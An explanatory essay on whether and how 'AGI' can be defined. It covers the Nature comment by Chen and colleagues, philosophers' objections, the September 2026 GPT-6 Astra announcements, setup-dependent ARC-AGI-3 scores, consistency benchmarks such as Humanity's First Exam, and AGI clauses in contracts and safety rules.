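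This goal suggests what to work on, such as models of the world that help a system plan in new situations. But Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks count as useful. If one system learns chemistry quickly and another learns languages quickly, we can't tell which is closer to the goal without deciding how much each subject matters. Their proposal therefore only partly passes their own third test. It also still uses human performance as a threshold, and sets it higher than most definitions of AGI do by requiring a system to exceed people at everything they do.

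The argument for specialists is also hard to test, because Goldfeder and colleagues count a broad model as specialised if it sends different tasks to different parts of itself. On that reading, a single system that succeeded at both proteins and laundry would not count against their argument.

### Clear cases without an exact boundary

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, defended the term "AGI" in a comment in Nature in February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that any exact threshold for general intelligence is "inevitably arbitrary", but that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from evidence that accumulates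 through conversation and problem-solving, though no single test is conclusive.

According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California San Diego, Chen and his co-authors argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mechanism or superhuman ability, since no person meets all of these conditions or needs to. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary science. Leading models had already reached the first two tiers. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Few people reach the third tier, so Chen and his co-authors conclude that current models have general intelligence insofar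 as individual humans do.

A word can be useful without an exact boundary. But clear examples help most in judging candidates that closely resemble them, and a language model resembles a person in some ways and not in others, so someone still has to decide which resemblances matter. Several philosophers who commented at Daily Nous raised this problem. Daniel Story noted that the Nature piece first describes general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet dismisses the demand for a body as a human-centred bias, although some of those tasks involve movement. The piece argues that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

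Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored answers could hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. This is a good objection to equating intelligence with behaviour, but it matters less for a research goal, because a developer who wants a system to diagnose illnesses mainly needs it to be right about new patients.

Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have applied universality to intelligence as he did to computation. If acting intelligently includes acting in time, a universal machine may be less intelligent than the faster machine it simulates.

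*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the Nature piece, makes a different complaint, that Chen and his co-authors move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Someone could accept that a chatbot is generally intelligent in the everyday sense and still deny that it is the AGI that companies have promised.

If their conclusion is right and models had already reached AGI by early 2026, researchers can no longer use it as a goal to decide what to work on next.

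### Directions from a distance

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared aiming for AGI to driving to the Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away but becomes vague on arrival.

For example, San Francisco and San Jose are about 70 kilometres apart, and New York is more than 4,000 kilometres from both. Two pilots flying from New York, one to each city, would set off in directions at most about one degree apart. But a driver in Palo Alto, between the two cities, would have to choose between nearly opposite directions.

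When the term AGI was new, it could guide research without a precise definition. Musser describes it as the name under which a small community kept trying to build thinking machines when the rest of the field had given up. Goertzel recalls that anyone who even talked about it seemed like "a nutcase" to others. At that stage, a program that could learn several unrelated tasks would have been progress by almost any definition. Researchers only needed to tell which of two projects led towards broader abilities.

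Current definitions of AGI imply different research priorities. Under the checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues, a developer would work on long-term memory, because GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. Chollet's measure favours learning from fewer examples, and OpenAI's charter favours whatever work is worth the most money. A laboratory that names only AGI as its goal has not told its staff which of these to do first.

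Experts also disagree about whether AGI already exists, and they could do so even if they agreed on everything current models can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because mastering language lets a system attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Goertzel finds that GPT-6 Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

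*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published in Noema in 2023, predicted that people will decide in hindsight which AI systems were the first AGI. It compared them to ENIAC, built in 1945, which historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later machines are far better. But historians can confirm from ENIAC's design that it could repeat instructions and choose between them according to conditions. Nobody has found a feature of AI systems that would show as clearly whether they are general.

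### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day, Ben Thompson (2026) published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, in which Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Bu Shuqing reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that Brockman expected the field to cross most people's threshold for AGI with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one. This is very close to how Irving describes the arrival of AGI.

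Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had made the same declaration once before that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Both men's companies benefit if customers believe the announcement. That supports Bender and Hanna's charge, though it does not make the announcement false.

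Neither man named a definition or a test, so the AGI Society checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. It found none that was generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which requires operating a computer; 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark for AGI. Other proposals had no result for Astra, and for Turing's imitation game the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

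The comparison also had to separate Astra's work from that of other systems. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. A company can therefore have several impressive abilities without any one of its systems having them all.

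One proposal on the AGI Society's list works as a finish line. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage described ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but Marcus and Brundage named the tasks and the pass mark in advance. An announcement that AGI has been achieved needs at least that much precision. Not everyone has to accept the same test, because others can check a claim to have passed a named one.

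### One model with two scores

Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal of each game. ARC Prize tested Astra with two setups. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used features of OpenAI's software that kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.

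| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at maximum effort. With OpenAI's features, the model did better at the lowest setting than it did at any setting without them.

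OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported a similar effect with Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 99.95% with Strands Agents' setup, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

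Neither of Astra's scores should be treated as the model's true ability. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But human players remembered their reasoning between moves, so the setup that preserves the model's reasoning is closer to how people played. Whether a system was Turing complete also depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. In both cases, the result describes the whole system, and anyone who reports it has to specify what the system included.

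A score below 100% can still be above the human average. People collectively solved every game, but the score measures how few actions a player needs, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the official test games were about as hard, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard setup. When its reasoning was kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

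ARC Prize still did not call Astra an AGI. Its definition of AGI requires matching human efficiency at learning any skill. Passing its test requires less, because the games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote another of Chollet's criteria, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI.

### Right once and right every time

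*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), comes close to testing that criterion. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and solved every question family at least once. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers.

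Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right with a probability of

0.97^4 ≈ 0.89.

So the lower figure reflects occasional mistakes more than a lack of ability. But those mistakes add up when one system does a long job without supervision. At the same error rate, it would complete twenty steps in a row without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

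The results also understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. People make careless mistakes too, as Chen and his co-authors point out, so a fair comparison needs the human error rate on the same questions.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates ability from consistency by asking each question in several wordings. It classes a model's knowledge as reliable if it answers every version correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. Of two models with 60% accuracy, one might answer 60% of the questions correctly in every wording, while the other answers every question correctly in 60% of its wordings. The first has large gaps in its knowledge, while the second could improve a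 great deal just by becoming more consistent. A research goal that requires "human-level" performance has to specify which of these it means.

### Contracts and rules

A contract needs more precision than an announcement, because the two sides may have opposite interests in how to read it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly uses a $100 billion profit test for AGI, which avoids the argument about intelligence by relying on something an accountant can check. But the test has little to do with generality, since one very successful narrow product could pass it. The reported wording also leaves room for dispute, because systems that "can generate" such profits may not have generated them yet.

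A rule based on a benchmark would have other weaknesses. Suppose a law required extra safety checks for any system that scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would be exempt with the standard setup but covered with the extra software, although the model is the same. A developer could avoid the checks by submitting the version without the extra software and adding it after approval. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the setup, the number of tries, who runs the test and which later changes require a retest, and with those details it would not need the word "AGI".
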